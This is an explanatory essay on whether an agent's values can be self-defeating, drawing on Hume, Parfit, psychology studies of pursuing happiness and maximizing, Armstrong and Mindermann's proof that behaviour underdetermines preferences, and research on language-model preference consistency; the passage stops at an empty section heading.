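# Can an agent's values be shown to be self-defeating?

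## What does it mean for an agent's values to be self-defeating?

An agent's values are self-defeating when the agent achieves them less well because it pursues them. Philosophers have made this objection to egoism (the view that each person should do whatever is best for himself), utilitarianism (the view that people should produce the greatest total of benefits minus burdens) and several theories of rational choice. The objection is appealing partly because a critic who can establish it does not have to argue about what is worth wanting, since the agent fails by a standard it already accepts. Several other objections sound similar but need quite different support.

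Suppose a collector's only final aim, the only thing she wants for its own sake, is to own as many intact antique bottles as possible. She has three hundred and buys thirty a year, but she breaks forty a year because she takes every bottle down each week to look it over. Her brother inherited a similar collection and has no interest in it. He keeps it in a locked cupboard and has never lost a bottle.

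The collector might be mistaken about means. Perhaps she believes that regular handling keeps old glass from cracking. If so, learning that it doesn't would correct her mistake, and she could go on wanting bottles exactly as before.

Now suppose she knows everything about glass and still cannot leave the shelves alone, because anyone who cared about bottles as she does would keep checking them. Her values are then self-defeating in the strict sense. This claim is both causal and comparative, since it says that wanting bottles so much causes her to own fewer than she would if she cared less.

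A moralist might object instead that old bottles are not worth a life's devotion, but that objection would be just as strong if she never broke one. An evolutionary critic might predict that collectors like her will die out, since they spend on bottles what other people spend on their children. That prediction is about a population, not about whether any collector achieves her aim. Collectors could die out even if their shelves stayed full all their lives, and a hopeless aim could survive if parents reliably passed it on.

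Critics easily move from saying that values are self-defeating to making other charges, and the best documented of these moves is to conclude that the values should be given up. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) says that philosophers working on ethics, decision theory, politics and rational belief commonly treat self-defeat as enough to reject a theory, and thinks they are wrong to. A critic who counts the collector's broken bottles as losses is judging them by her aim, and falling short of an aim doesn't by itself show that the aim is worthless.

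### What reason can judge

People want most things for the sake of something else. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to one of his *Enquiries*, David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. He can't say why he hates pain, since he does not avoid it for the sake of anything further. For this man, exercise and health are instrumental aims, and freedom from pain is a final one. Hume argues that the chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so there must be final aims, which are desirable on their own account.

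Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's aims, whatever they are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a person who falls short of this because they have resolved to quit smoking but take no steps towards quitting.

Hume held that reason can correct an agent's beliefs and choice of means, but not the desires themselves. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise*, he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", using "passions" to include desires as well as emotions. He argued that a belief can be mistaken because it represents the world, whereas a desire, like thirst, represents nothing and so cannot be mistaken. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the agent acts on it by choosing means that will not produce the end.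 Even then, he added, the fault strictly lies in the judgment. He therefore concluded, notoriously, that a man who would rather see the world destroyed than his finger scratched does nothing contrary to reason.

On this view, a critic can correct the collector's beliefs about glass and the effects of handling it, but nothing else.

Philosophers often call the doctrine that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality "Humean", but it is doubtful that Hume held it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some scholars conclude that Hume rejected practical rationality altogether, because if only beliefs can be unreasonable, then failing to take the means to one's ends is not unreasonable. The same entry repeats an example from the philosopher John Broome that poses a problem for Hume. A man knows that his hotel is on fire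 and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. None of his beliefs is false, yet he is plainly irrational. A collector who knows that handling bottles breaks them, and who could stop but doesn't, is in much the same position.

The attitudes of the man on the sill do not fit together. He could fix this by climbing out, by ceasing to intend to live, or by ceasing to believe that the window is the only way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists these three options, and on one common reading of the requirement, any of them will do. Some philosophers object to treating the options alike. But if that reading is correct, coherence does not specifically require him to give up his aim.

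Coherence also doesn't show that an agent has good reason for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will start it. He is coherent when he decides to press it. If reasons come from desires, he also ought to press it. If reasons come from what is valuable regardless of what anyone desires, he presumably ought not to. People who hold these two views can agree on every fact about his psychology and still disagree about whether he ought to press the button.

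### Direct and indirect, individual and collective

The standard vocabulary for self-defeat comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit wrote about theories that give people aims, such as the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. His definitions carry over to an agent's values when applied to the agent's aims.

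Parfit distinguishes direct from indirect self-defeat, and individual from collective self-defeat. Self-defeat is direct when agents achieve their aims less well because they succeed in doing what the aims recommend. It is indirect when they achieve their aims less well because they try to achieve them, or are disposed to. Either kind can be individual, when one agent's pursuit damages that agent's own aims, or collective, when the damage appears when several agents behave in the same way.

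| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, individual | An agent that tries to achieve its aims will, on the whole, achieve them less well. | A novelist who wants to be happy would have to care less about her books in order never to overwork, and would then find writing dull. |
| Indirect, collective | If several agents try to achieve their aims, they will achieve them less well. | People who all cared only about doing the most good would lose the attachments from which most happiness comes. |
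| Direct, individual | An agent that successfully follows its aims is certain, by doing so, to achieve them less well than if it had not. | A man who at every moment serves only his present aims never tidies up, and so gets less done at each later moment. |
| Direct, collective | If all the agents successfully follow their aims, each is certain to achieve its own less well than if none had. | Commuters who all drive, because driving is quicker for each, travel more slowly than if they all took buses. |

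In Parfit's usage, someone "successfully follows" an aim when they do whichever available act best achieves it. The most famous case of direct collective self-defeat is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each make the choice that shortens their own sentence, and both serve longer than if neither had. The most famous case of indirect individual self-defeat is the paradox of hedonism, the old observation that happiness is harder to reach for people who aim at it.

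Parfit argues that an agent with a single unchanging aim cannot suffer direct individual self-defeat. If the agent's acts over a lifetime achieve the aim as well as possible, then each act was the best one available, so it cannot be certain that following the aim makes matters worse. The same reasoning applies to a group whose members all share one aim. Direct self-defeat can occur only when aims differ, either between people or between one person's earlier and later selves.

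Fullhart borrows an example of the latter from the philosopher Brian Hedden. A twenty-year-old Russian nobleman is fervently left-wing and knows that by middle age he will be just as fervently right-wing. He can bind himself now to give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age, his values at the time favor giving, whatever he does at the other age. So he gives twice and the gifts cancel out, though at both ages he would have preferred making neither gift.

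The collector avoids this problem because her love of bottles never changes, so any self-defeat she suffers must be indirect. Parfit thinks cases in which an agent does badly through incompetence are not worth discussing, because the fault is in the agent and is no objection to the aim. He cares about cases in which an agent's disposition does harm even though the agent never chooses a worse act over a better one. In one such case, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he offers the only other driver a large reward, payable at his house, for a lift home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. Both of them can work out that he wouldn't pay, so the other driver leaves without him. He spends the night in the desert because of his disposition, though he has made no error.

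A collector who keeps breaking her bottles by handling them does not necessarily have self-defeating values. If she is just clumsy, or could leave the bottles alone with a little effort, the fault is in how she acts on her values, and a padded rack will solve the problem. If nobody could care that much about bottles and still leave them alone, the caring itself causes the damage, and her values are self-defeating.

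Faults in an aim are harder to separate from faults in the agent than Parfit suggests. He says that the Self-interest Theory, at least, is not too difficult to follow, but Adams (1989) disagrees in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*. Most people find it hard to know what will be best for them. A moral code might guide them to their own good more reliably than their own judgment does, yet they might be psychologically unable to believe this when it mattered. Adams regards that as a potentially serious criticism of the theory, and it is hard to see why it should count only against the people. If a failing accompanies an aim in everyone who holds it, there is little difference between a bad aim and a bad agent.

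Still, as Parfit uses the term, an aim is self-defeating only for certain people during certain periods, not in itself. The collector's aim would be harmless in someone who shared her enthusiasm but had a different temperament.

### By what standard?

A critic who says a collector's values are self-defeating may be using an internal or an external standard. An internal standard judges her only by her own aims, so she fails it if she wanted intact bottles and they broke. An external standard, such as the claim that a good life needs friends, has authority that does not come from her aims. External standards are easy to find, but they may not give her a reason to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Philippa Foot with the point that the rules of a club may apply to a man whatever his ends and still give him no reason to obey them. A critic who appeals to an external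 standard therefore needs to explain why the collector should care about it.

The critic would like a neutral standard, one that agent and critic can both accept without first agreeing on what is worth wanting. Comparing morality with self-interest, Parfit notes that each kind of reason is supreme in its own terms, and he asks where anyone could find a "neutral scale" on which to weigh them. Philosophers have since looked for such a standard in the consistency of an agent's preferences, its practical success, its survival, and the minimal requirements for being an agent.

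Parfit is right that an argument from self-defeat "needs no assumptions", because the theory under attack fails in its own terms, so self-defeat seems to offer a way round the search. But the verdict depends on exactly what the final aim is. Parfit imagines two people, each trying to scratch his own back. They would do better to scratch each other's if each wants the itch to stop, but worse if each wants to be the one who scratches his own back. The collector could try the same defence. If she had wanted all along both to own bottles and to hold them, the breakages would be a drawback of holding them, and the critic would have to show that she was losing too much by her own reckoning.

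Even a bad aim can also pass an internal standard, provided that the agent is good at achieving it. As Parfit puts it, "Many bad theories do not condemn themselves." If the collector's final aim had been to break antique bottles, her weekly inspections would have served it, and the aim would not have been self-defeating.

The central difficulty is that a standard the agent already accepts may be too weak to show a fault in its values, while a stronger one may assume what is in dispute. Parfit's three versions of the theory that people have most reason to pursue their present aims show how strengthening the standard replaces the first problem with the second. The Instrumental version takes the aims as given and assesses only the means, so the collector should find a way to stop breaking bottles, but her wish to own them is not in question. The Deliberative version counts only the aims she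 would have if she knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly, but even then she might want the bottles as much as ever. On the Critical version, some aims are irrational in themselves and provide no reason to act, even if they survive reflection. The critic can now condemn the wish for bottles as well as the handling, but must first establish that the wish is irrational, which the collector has never granted.

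## Can observation show that an aim defeats itself?

The bottle collector is easy to judge because the story stipulates what she wants. A critic of a real person has to find out the person's final aim and whether pursuing it makes the person achieve less of it. This is easiest when people readily say what they want and a researcher can measure whether they got it. Happiness nearly meets both conditions, and psychologists have used it to test the paradox of hedonism.

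### Trying to be happy

In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) had people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, chosen because its discords make it hard to say whether the music is pleasant. Some participants only listened. Others tried to feel as happy as possible, kept adjusting a slider to show how happy they felt, or did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after. Monitoring happiness with the slider lowered it, both on a numerical scale and on a drawn face that participants could adjust from a frown to a smile. Trying to be happy mainly lowered mood.

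The researchers called these results preliminary and noted that monitoring might have made people's reports more accurate without making the people less happy. Someone who was not attending to her feelings may assume afterwards that the music cheered her up, since music is supposed to.

In the last week of 1999, the same researchers asked 475 people how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve, and later asked how much they had enjoyed it. Of these people, 83% were disappointed. Enjoyment fell short of expectations by 2.43 points on a ten-point scale for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 for those who had planned none.

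These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a person can be disappointed and still have had a better evening than someone who expected nothing. Schooler and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.82 when they related expected enjoyment to the change from expected to actual enjoyment. If that is in scale points, people who expected one point more enjoyment fell 0.82 points further short of their expectations, but still enjoyed the night about 0.18 points more. Their result for preparation is more relevant. Among people with equal expectations, those who had planned to spend more time preparing enjoyed the night less. But the study did not assign preparation time, so these people may have differed in other ways.

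Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, proposed that the more people value something, the higher the standard they judge their progress by, and the more easily they are disappointed. A disappointed student can still get high grades, but a person who is disappointed at how happy she feels is already less happy. The researchers expected this mostly when things are going well, because someone who feels flat at her own birthday party can't blame the circumstances.

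The first study surveyed 59 women in the Denver area and used a seven-item scale to measure how much each valued happiness. Among women who had been under little stress, those who valued happiness more were considerably worse off. The standardized coefficient was −0.75 for the balance of good moods over bad, −0.60 for satisfaction with life, and 0.59 for symptoms of depression. Among women under heavy stress, all three coefficients were close to zero.

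Since unhappiness might lead people to value happiness, Mauss and colleagues then ran an experiment, with 69 women in the final analysis. About half read a fake newspaper article on the benefits of being happy. The rest read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a man losing his wife. Among those who saw the skater, women who had read about happiness reported a less positive balance of feelings than the others, and which article they had read accounted for about 15% of the variation in that balance. A less direct measure of mood, how much the women liked two abstract shapes, gave a similar result. The women who had read about happiness were also more disappointed with their own feelings after the skater film (3.06 against 1.71 on a nine-point scale), and this disappointment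 statistically accounted for the effect on reported mood. Among those who saw the sad film, the article made no significant difference.

This experiment comes closest to the evidence a critic of hedonism needs, because the women encouraged to value happiness more were randomly assigned. It was small, though, and all the participants were women in the United States. The article also recommended happiness as a route to success, health and popularity, so some readers may have come to want it as a means rather than for its own sake.

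Later work suggests that wanting happiness is not itself harmful. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) studied 1,815 people in five samples and found that the 2011 scale measures two traits as if they were one. The first is aspiring to happiness, which involves agreeing with statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me." The second is concern about happiness, the tendency to judge how happy one is and worry about the answer. In the three samples used to study well-being, concern had an average correlation of −0.44 with overall well-being, and aspiration −0.05. Among people who were equally concerned, those who aspired more to happiness had, if anything, higher well-being.

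In one of these samples, 159 women kept a diary for eight days. Those who were more concerned about happiness at the start had more negative feelings about their reactions to the best event of each day, and women with more of these feelings had lower well-being six months later. Zerwas and colleagues did not manipulate either trait, so they could not establish what caused what. They advised researchers to stop using the old scale. People may agree with one of its items, "I would like to be happier than I generally am," simply because they are unhappy.

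Attempts to repeat the earlier findings have had mixed results. A replication study, *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, again linked valuing happiness to depression and loneliness, while people who "prioritized positivity", by planning their days around things they enjoy, did better. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* reported a significant overall link between valuing happiness and only one of three measures of well-being in a sample of Spanish women. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes research in which Japanese and Taiwanese students who valued happiness more had higher well-being, perhaps because they looked for happiness in the company of others.

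The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the old paradox. Some people who want to be happy keep checking whether they are, and the checking probably makes them less happy. Wanting and checking tend to go together, and the correlation between aspiration and concern averaged 0.55 in the three samples just mentioned. But plenty of people want to be happy without checking much. This fits Parfit's view that an aim is self-defeating only for certain people at certain times.

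### Better jobs, less satisfaction

In the happiness studies, at least, everyone agrees on which outcome would count as success. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) studied a case in which success on one measure went with failure on another. Using a distinction from the economist Herbert Simon, they compared "maximizers", who search for the best option, with "satisficers", who stop at the first one that is good enough. In the fall of 2001, they gave a questionnaire on maximizing to 548 students at 11 colleges and universities who were about to look for jobs, and surveyed them again in February and May.

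The maximizers found jobs with an average starting salary of $44,515, compared with $37,085 for the satisficers. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for university rank, grades and subject. Yet the maximizers were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, scoring 7.02 on a nine-point scale, while the satisficers scored 7.58. They also felt worse in all three surveys, spent more time fantasizing about jobs they weren't pursuing, and were more inclined to wish they had pursued more options.

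The study has weaknesses. The salary and satisfaction results come from little more than a hundred students, and nobody assigned them to maximize. The questionnaire also included the statement "When shopping, I have a hard time finding clothes that I really love", which a person might agree with because she is hard to please rather than because she is looking for the best. Maximizers already felt worse in the first survey, although controlling for this did not remove the link between dwelling on other options and being dissatisfied.

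But suppose maximizing did cause both the higher pay and the lower satisfaction. A student whose final aim was to earn as much as possible furthered that aim by maximizing, even though she ended up disappointed. If she wanted a good salary only because she expected it to make her content, she was pursuing contentment in a way that reduced it. If she wanted the best job all things considered, the pay and satisfaction figures can't show whether maximizing helped her, because the researchers did not measure working conditions, colleagues or prospects. Iyengar and colleagues end by asking which should come first when the value of an outcome conflicts with the well-being of the person who chose it. A critic who says that the maximizers defeated themselves assumes that their well-being should come first.

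### Many aims for the same behaviour

One way to infer the students' aims from what they do is revealed preference, the method economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. Because this method assumes that people choose rationally, it can never show that anyone's choices defeat their aims. If the collector handles her bottles and breaks them, the method implies that she preferred this to the alternatives.

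An observer who allows that an agent may fail at its aims has to infer both what the agent wants and how well the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Their paper is about machines that learn what people want by observing them, but the result applies to any observer.

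One model of an agent has three parts. A *policy*, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation it could face. A *reward function*, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants to take it. A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer sees the policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that could have produced it, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

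Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

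For the collector, at least five explanations fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she chooses | How well she does by that aim |
|---|---|---|
| Intact bottles | Sensibly on the whole, but she can't leave the shelves alone | Badly, since she breaks more than she buys |
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the most rewarding act | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine regardless of any reward | She has nothing to fall short of |
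| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the least rewarding act | As badly as possible |
| Broken bottles | She acts on this wish as an ordinary collector would act on the opposite wish | Badly, since a hammer would be quicker |

The last explanation comes from a general method. For any planner *p*, define a reversed planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If *p* and *R* produce the policy, then so do −*p* and −*R*, because the two reversals cancel out.

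Giving the collector a locked cabinet and watching what she does doesn't help us choose between the explanations. If she gratefully hands the key to her brother, a believer in the first explanation will say that she has found a way to protect her bottles. But the other explanations also predict that she will hand it over, because doing so was always part of her policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly an agent does by its "regret", the most reward it could have expected minus the reward it can expect from its actual policy. Regret is zero if the collector wants to do exactly what she does, and as large as it can be at every step if she wants to avoid it, so the same behaviour is compatible with both complete success and complete failure. A helper who tries to do what she wants without knowing which explanation is true runs a serious risk, because whatever the helper does, there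 is some reward function under which it is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right one

Most of the explanations in the table are ridiculous, and an obvious reason to reject them is that they seem contrived. When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is usually enough to reject theories built just to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it is not enough to reject the contrived explanations here.

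They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs a correct pair of planner and reward needs only a short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, to output the agent's policy. No correct pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the contrived pairs. For example, to describe a collector who wants to do exactly what she does, it can give each act a reward of 1 if the policy includes it and 0 if not, and add a planner that picks the act with the highest reward. The complexity of the contrived explanations is therefore always within a small constant of the lowest possible for a correct pair.

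The reversed explanation remains possible for a different reason. It is about as complex as the original because the two differ only by two changes of sign. To get from a collector who wants intact bottles to one who wants broken ones, the program has to negate the reward and reverse the planner. Even if the intended explanation were the shortest of all, it would be only a few characters shorter than its opposite, which is a weak basis for deciding what someone wants.

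These claims depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct explanation, but only if one already knew which explanation was correct. Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the problem in place, because the collector who follows a fixed routine needs no more computation than the routine itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be of similar complexity would exclude the most extreme cases, but they reply that one could then divide the complexity between the two in whatever proportion the rule demanded.

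They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the contrived ones, but this argument is weaker. They observe that a full account of someone's biases is very detailed, that people in different cultures judge rationality differently, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer aims from behaviour. They present the conclusion as a conjecture. These points show that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest description of it might well refer to what people want and how they go wrong. The collector's fondness for bottles and her urge to check on them might be the most economical summary of her habits. That would help the critic somewhat, although it would not rule out the reversed explanation.

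A sceptic could object that an argument like this would undermine physics as well. The history of the universe also follows from a "law" that simply lists everything that happens, and physicists do not take such laws seriously. But someone who only wants to predict events can use any theory that yields the same history. The competing explanations of the collector's behaviour also make the same predictions, but they differ completely on what would have counted as doing better, and a critic has to know that to show that the collector's aim is self-defeating.

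### What a critic can add

The simplest remedy is to ask the collector what she wants, but her answer is evidence only if we assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. She says that she wants intact bottles. Saying so is part of her behaviour, so every explanation in the table already covers it. For example, if she wants to do exactly what she does, then one of the things she wants to do is say that she wants intact bottles.

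That assumption is usually safe for bottles, but less so for happiness. Schooler and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked students how happy they had been over the past month and how many dates they had gone on. When the question about dates came first, the answers correlated at 0.66. When it came second, the correlation was close to zero. The students seem to have judged their happiness by whatever was on their minds. If so, a person may be wrong both about whether happiness is her final aim and about whether she has achieved it.

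Feelings of regret seem harder to fake. If the collector weeps over each broken bottle, it is hard to believe she wanted it broken. This assumes that people regret what frustrates their aims, which is often true, but regret can also mislead. In the job study, maximizers wished more often than others that they had pursued more options. If their regret correctly identified their mistake, they had searched too little, which is almost the opposite of the usual diagnosis. The technical measure of regret can't help here, because one must choose a reward function before calculating it.

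An observer could also look at how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob could beat it only by holding two particular cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice must either fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand wins the money. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

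Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might find a procedure that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than a half, which would suggest that she wants money. A procedure that estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is less than a half would suggest that she wants Bob. Inspecting her reasoning helps because the two procedures differ even when the resulting acts do not. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the states of a human brain have no labels, so an observer has to decide what they mean.

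People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few simple ones would let an observer learn the rest from data.

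The critic's choice of assumptions matters a great deal. A popular one in machine learning is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make random mistakes but are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them. If the collector had dropped one bottle in ten years, an observer who assumed this would correctly classify it as an accident. But she takes down every bottle every week, which is too regular to be random error, so the same observer would conclude that she likes handling bottles more than she minds breaking them. The observer would fail to identify almost anyone whose values are self-defeating, because such people's mistakes are systematic.

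To make the case against the collector, the critic has to assume a particular kind of systematic failing, for instance that people who are anxious about their possessions often can't stop checking on them even when it does harm. That assumption is about psychology, not about whether old bottles are worth wanting, so the collector could accept it without giving up any of her values, and the standard would still be internal. If she agrees that she wants intact bottles and can't keep her hands off them, counting the breakages is enough to show that she is failing by her own aim. To show that her aim causes the failure, the critic would also need to compare her with people who are otherwise like her but care less, as Mauss and colleagues tried to do by random assignment. If she insists that she wanted to handle the bottles all along, observing her for longer won't prove her wrong.

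### Do language models have consistent preferences?

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent has one set of preferences to find. Researchers have tested this assumption on large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that models' choices between outcomes largely fit a single utility function, which scores each outcome so that the model prefers whichever scores higher. The fit was closer in more capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and rankings fitted to some of their choices correctly predicted 94% of the others on average. It also reported a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. An observer then faces the problem of planner and reward again, and has to decide whether such a model does not want what it says it prefers or is bad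 at pursuing it.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single ranking often misdescribes a model's preferences. They had seven models make repeated choices in four tasks, including dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random variation around one ranking could not explain such cycles, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Other tests suggest that consistency depends on the subject. In financial choices, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found very few cycles, although the models violated a further condition, that the relative appeal of two options should not depend on what else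 is available. In moral dilemmas, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking of principles, and only 8 did so decisively. For GPT-5.2, the most consistent of the five models, 10 of 12 sets fitted a single ranking. If several rankings do lie behind a model's choices, a critic who averages them into one may wrongly conclude that the model is defeating its own aim, when it never had that aim.

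## Does self-defeat give a reason to abandon an aim?

Suppose the collector admits that she breaks bottles because she so badly wants them intact. She can still ask why she should stop wanting that. Her case is a poor test, because a critic can always suspect that she only lacks self-control. Philosophers have argued more about cases in which everyone knows the facts, reasons perfectly and does exactly what they should do given their aims, yet still does badly by those aims.

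### One dilemma, between two people and within one

In Fullhart's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police have arrested Andy and Betty for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. Each can stay silent or inform on the other, neither can influence the other's choice, and each wants to spend as little time in prison as possible.

| | Betty stays silent | Betty informs |
|---|---|---|
| Andy stays silent | Each serves 1 year | Andy serves 10 years, Betty goes free |
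| Andy informs | Andy goes free, Betty serves 10 years | Each serves 7 years |

If Betty stays silent, Andy saves himself a year by informing. If she informs, he saves three years by doing the same. Informing is therefore better for him whatever she does, and the same is true for her. So both inform and each serves seven years, when each could have served one. They serve the extra six years because both did what was best for themselves, not because either miscalculated or gave in to temptation. This makes it a case of direct collective self-defeat.

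The Russian nobleman, who gives $50,000 to the left when young and $50,000 to the right when old, has the same problem with himself. He ranks his four possible lives differently at each age:

| What he does | Rank at 20 | Rank at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only to the left | 1st | 4th |
| Gives nothing | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives only to the right | 4th | 1st |

At twenty he does better by giving, whatever he will do at sixty. If he won't give at sixty, giving now gets him the outcome he ranks first instead of second, and if he will, it gets him the one he ranks third instead of fourth. At sixty the same reasoning favors the other gift. He therefore gives away his entire $100,000 inheritance and ends up with the outcome he ranks third at both ages, although he could have had the one he ranks second at both by giving nothing.

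Andy and Betty follow the Self-interest Theory, and the nobleman follows the theory that people have most reason to pursue their present aims. A critic would like to conclude that both theories are mistaken, and perhaps that nobody should have such aims.

### When the disposition does the harm

Parfit does not conclude that an aim should be abandoned when it is indirectly self-defeating, meaning that the harm comes from being disposed to pursue it. His example is Kate, a novelist who wants to be happy but overworks because she cares so much about her books. She would be even less happy if she cared less. The Self-interest Theory gives Kate only one goal, that her life go as well as possible, so it implies that she should keep loving her books and put up with the overwork. The theory does hold that the most rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, but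 it does not make having that disposition a goal.

Someone who could lose the harmful disposition but keeps it is going against the theory, so the theory is not to blame for the result. Parfit compares him to a patient whose doctor tells him to move to a healthier climate, but who stays and dies.

This defence has the odd consequence that Kate has good reason to remain someone who does things that are irrational according to the theory. Parfit accepts this and calls it "rational irrationality". In an example named after the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe, and the man's best defence is to make himself so irrational that threats no longer work on him. Parfit argues that the man should do this under any plausible theory of rationality, so it is no objection to a theory that it sometimes implies we should become irrational.

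Parfit says much the same about consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which people ought to make outcomes as good as possible. People who cared only about doing good would lose the attachments that make most lives happy, and they would also deceive themselves. A man who wants someone dead can easily persuade himself that the death would be for the best, so outcomes will be better if people have a strong aversion to killing, even when they think it would do good. Consequentialism therefore implies that people should not become pure do-gooders. If someone acts on the best possible motives and makes an outcome worse, Parfit calls the act "blameless wrongdoing".

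Philosophers often make this defence by distinguishing a standard of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is the method people should use to choose. Fullhart mentions Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist", who does not normally ask whether his acts have the best consequences, but would not act on another motive if that were incompatible with a life that met the consequentialist standard. For the collector, the standard might be the number of intact bottles, and the best procedure might be never to open the cupboard.

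A person may be unable to change either her disposition or the beliefs that produce it. Parfit replies by imagining that Satan knows which theory is best and arranges for belief in it to have bad effects by its own standard. If the best moral theory forbids deceiving people, Satan makes those who believe it more deceitful in spite of themselves. This would be a reason to wish nobody believed the theory, but it would not make the theory false.

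The example works better for theories than for aims. An aim isn't true or false, so the collector can't say that hers is correct but unlucky. She can say that counting intact bottles as success gives her no reason to take them down every week. The harm comes from how having the aim affects her, and another person might have it safely.

Wiland argues in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) that Parfit has only moved the problem from acts to dispositions. Whatever makes people miss an aim when they choose acts for its sake can also make them miss it when they choose dispositions that way, because the trouble lies in choosing itself. In *The Limits of Maximization* (2010), Wiland makes the same argument about decision procedures. Consequentialists who recommend an indirect method still have to choose a procedure, and they can go wrong in the same ways as people choosing acts.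 For example, a man who resolves to stop monitoring his happiness may start monitoring whether he has stopped.

This can certainly happen, but how often is a question of psychology. The collector needs to be calm only once to give her brother the key, but every week to leave open shelves alone. Wiland's argument is most damaging if people fail to achieve some aims both when they pursue them and when they arrange not to. Such an aim would be hopeless, but a critic would still need to explain why a hopeless aim is not worth having.

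### When success does the harm

This defence doesn't work for Andy and Betty. They don't need a better decision procedure, because each has already done what the standard requires. As Fullhart points out, direct self-defeat looks like a problem with the standard of rightness itself.

Parfit nevertheless denies that the Self-interest Theory fails in its own terms here. He imagines a group of cooperators who boast to a self-interested group that they do better even by the standard of self-interest. The self-interested people reply that each cooperator is doing worse than he could, and is better off only because the others are irrational too. Parfit thinks both groups are right, because each cooperator benefits from the group's cooperation but would do even better by acting selfishly himself. But the Self-interest Theory is about what each person has reason to do, and it succeeds for each person.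 If Andy stays silent, he will serve a longer sentence than if he had informed, whatever Betty does.

The theory would fail as a code for everyone to follow together. If self-interested people had to choose what schools should teach, they would choose some form of morality. Parfit argues that a theory can apply to everyone without being such a code.

The nobleman can defend himself in the same way. He follows a theory about what to do at each time, and he always does what best serves the aims he has then. Believers in the Self-interest Theory would like to reject his theory because anyone who always follows it may achieve less over a lifetime. Parfit asks why they should then keep their own theory, since everyone may achieve less if everyone follows it. If they answer that their theory was never meant to guarantee success for groups, the nobleman can give the same answer about success over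 a lifetime. Parfit later rejects the Self-interest Theory, but for other reasons.

### Acts and patterns

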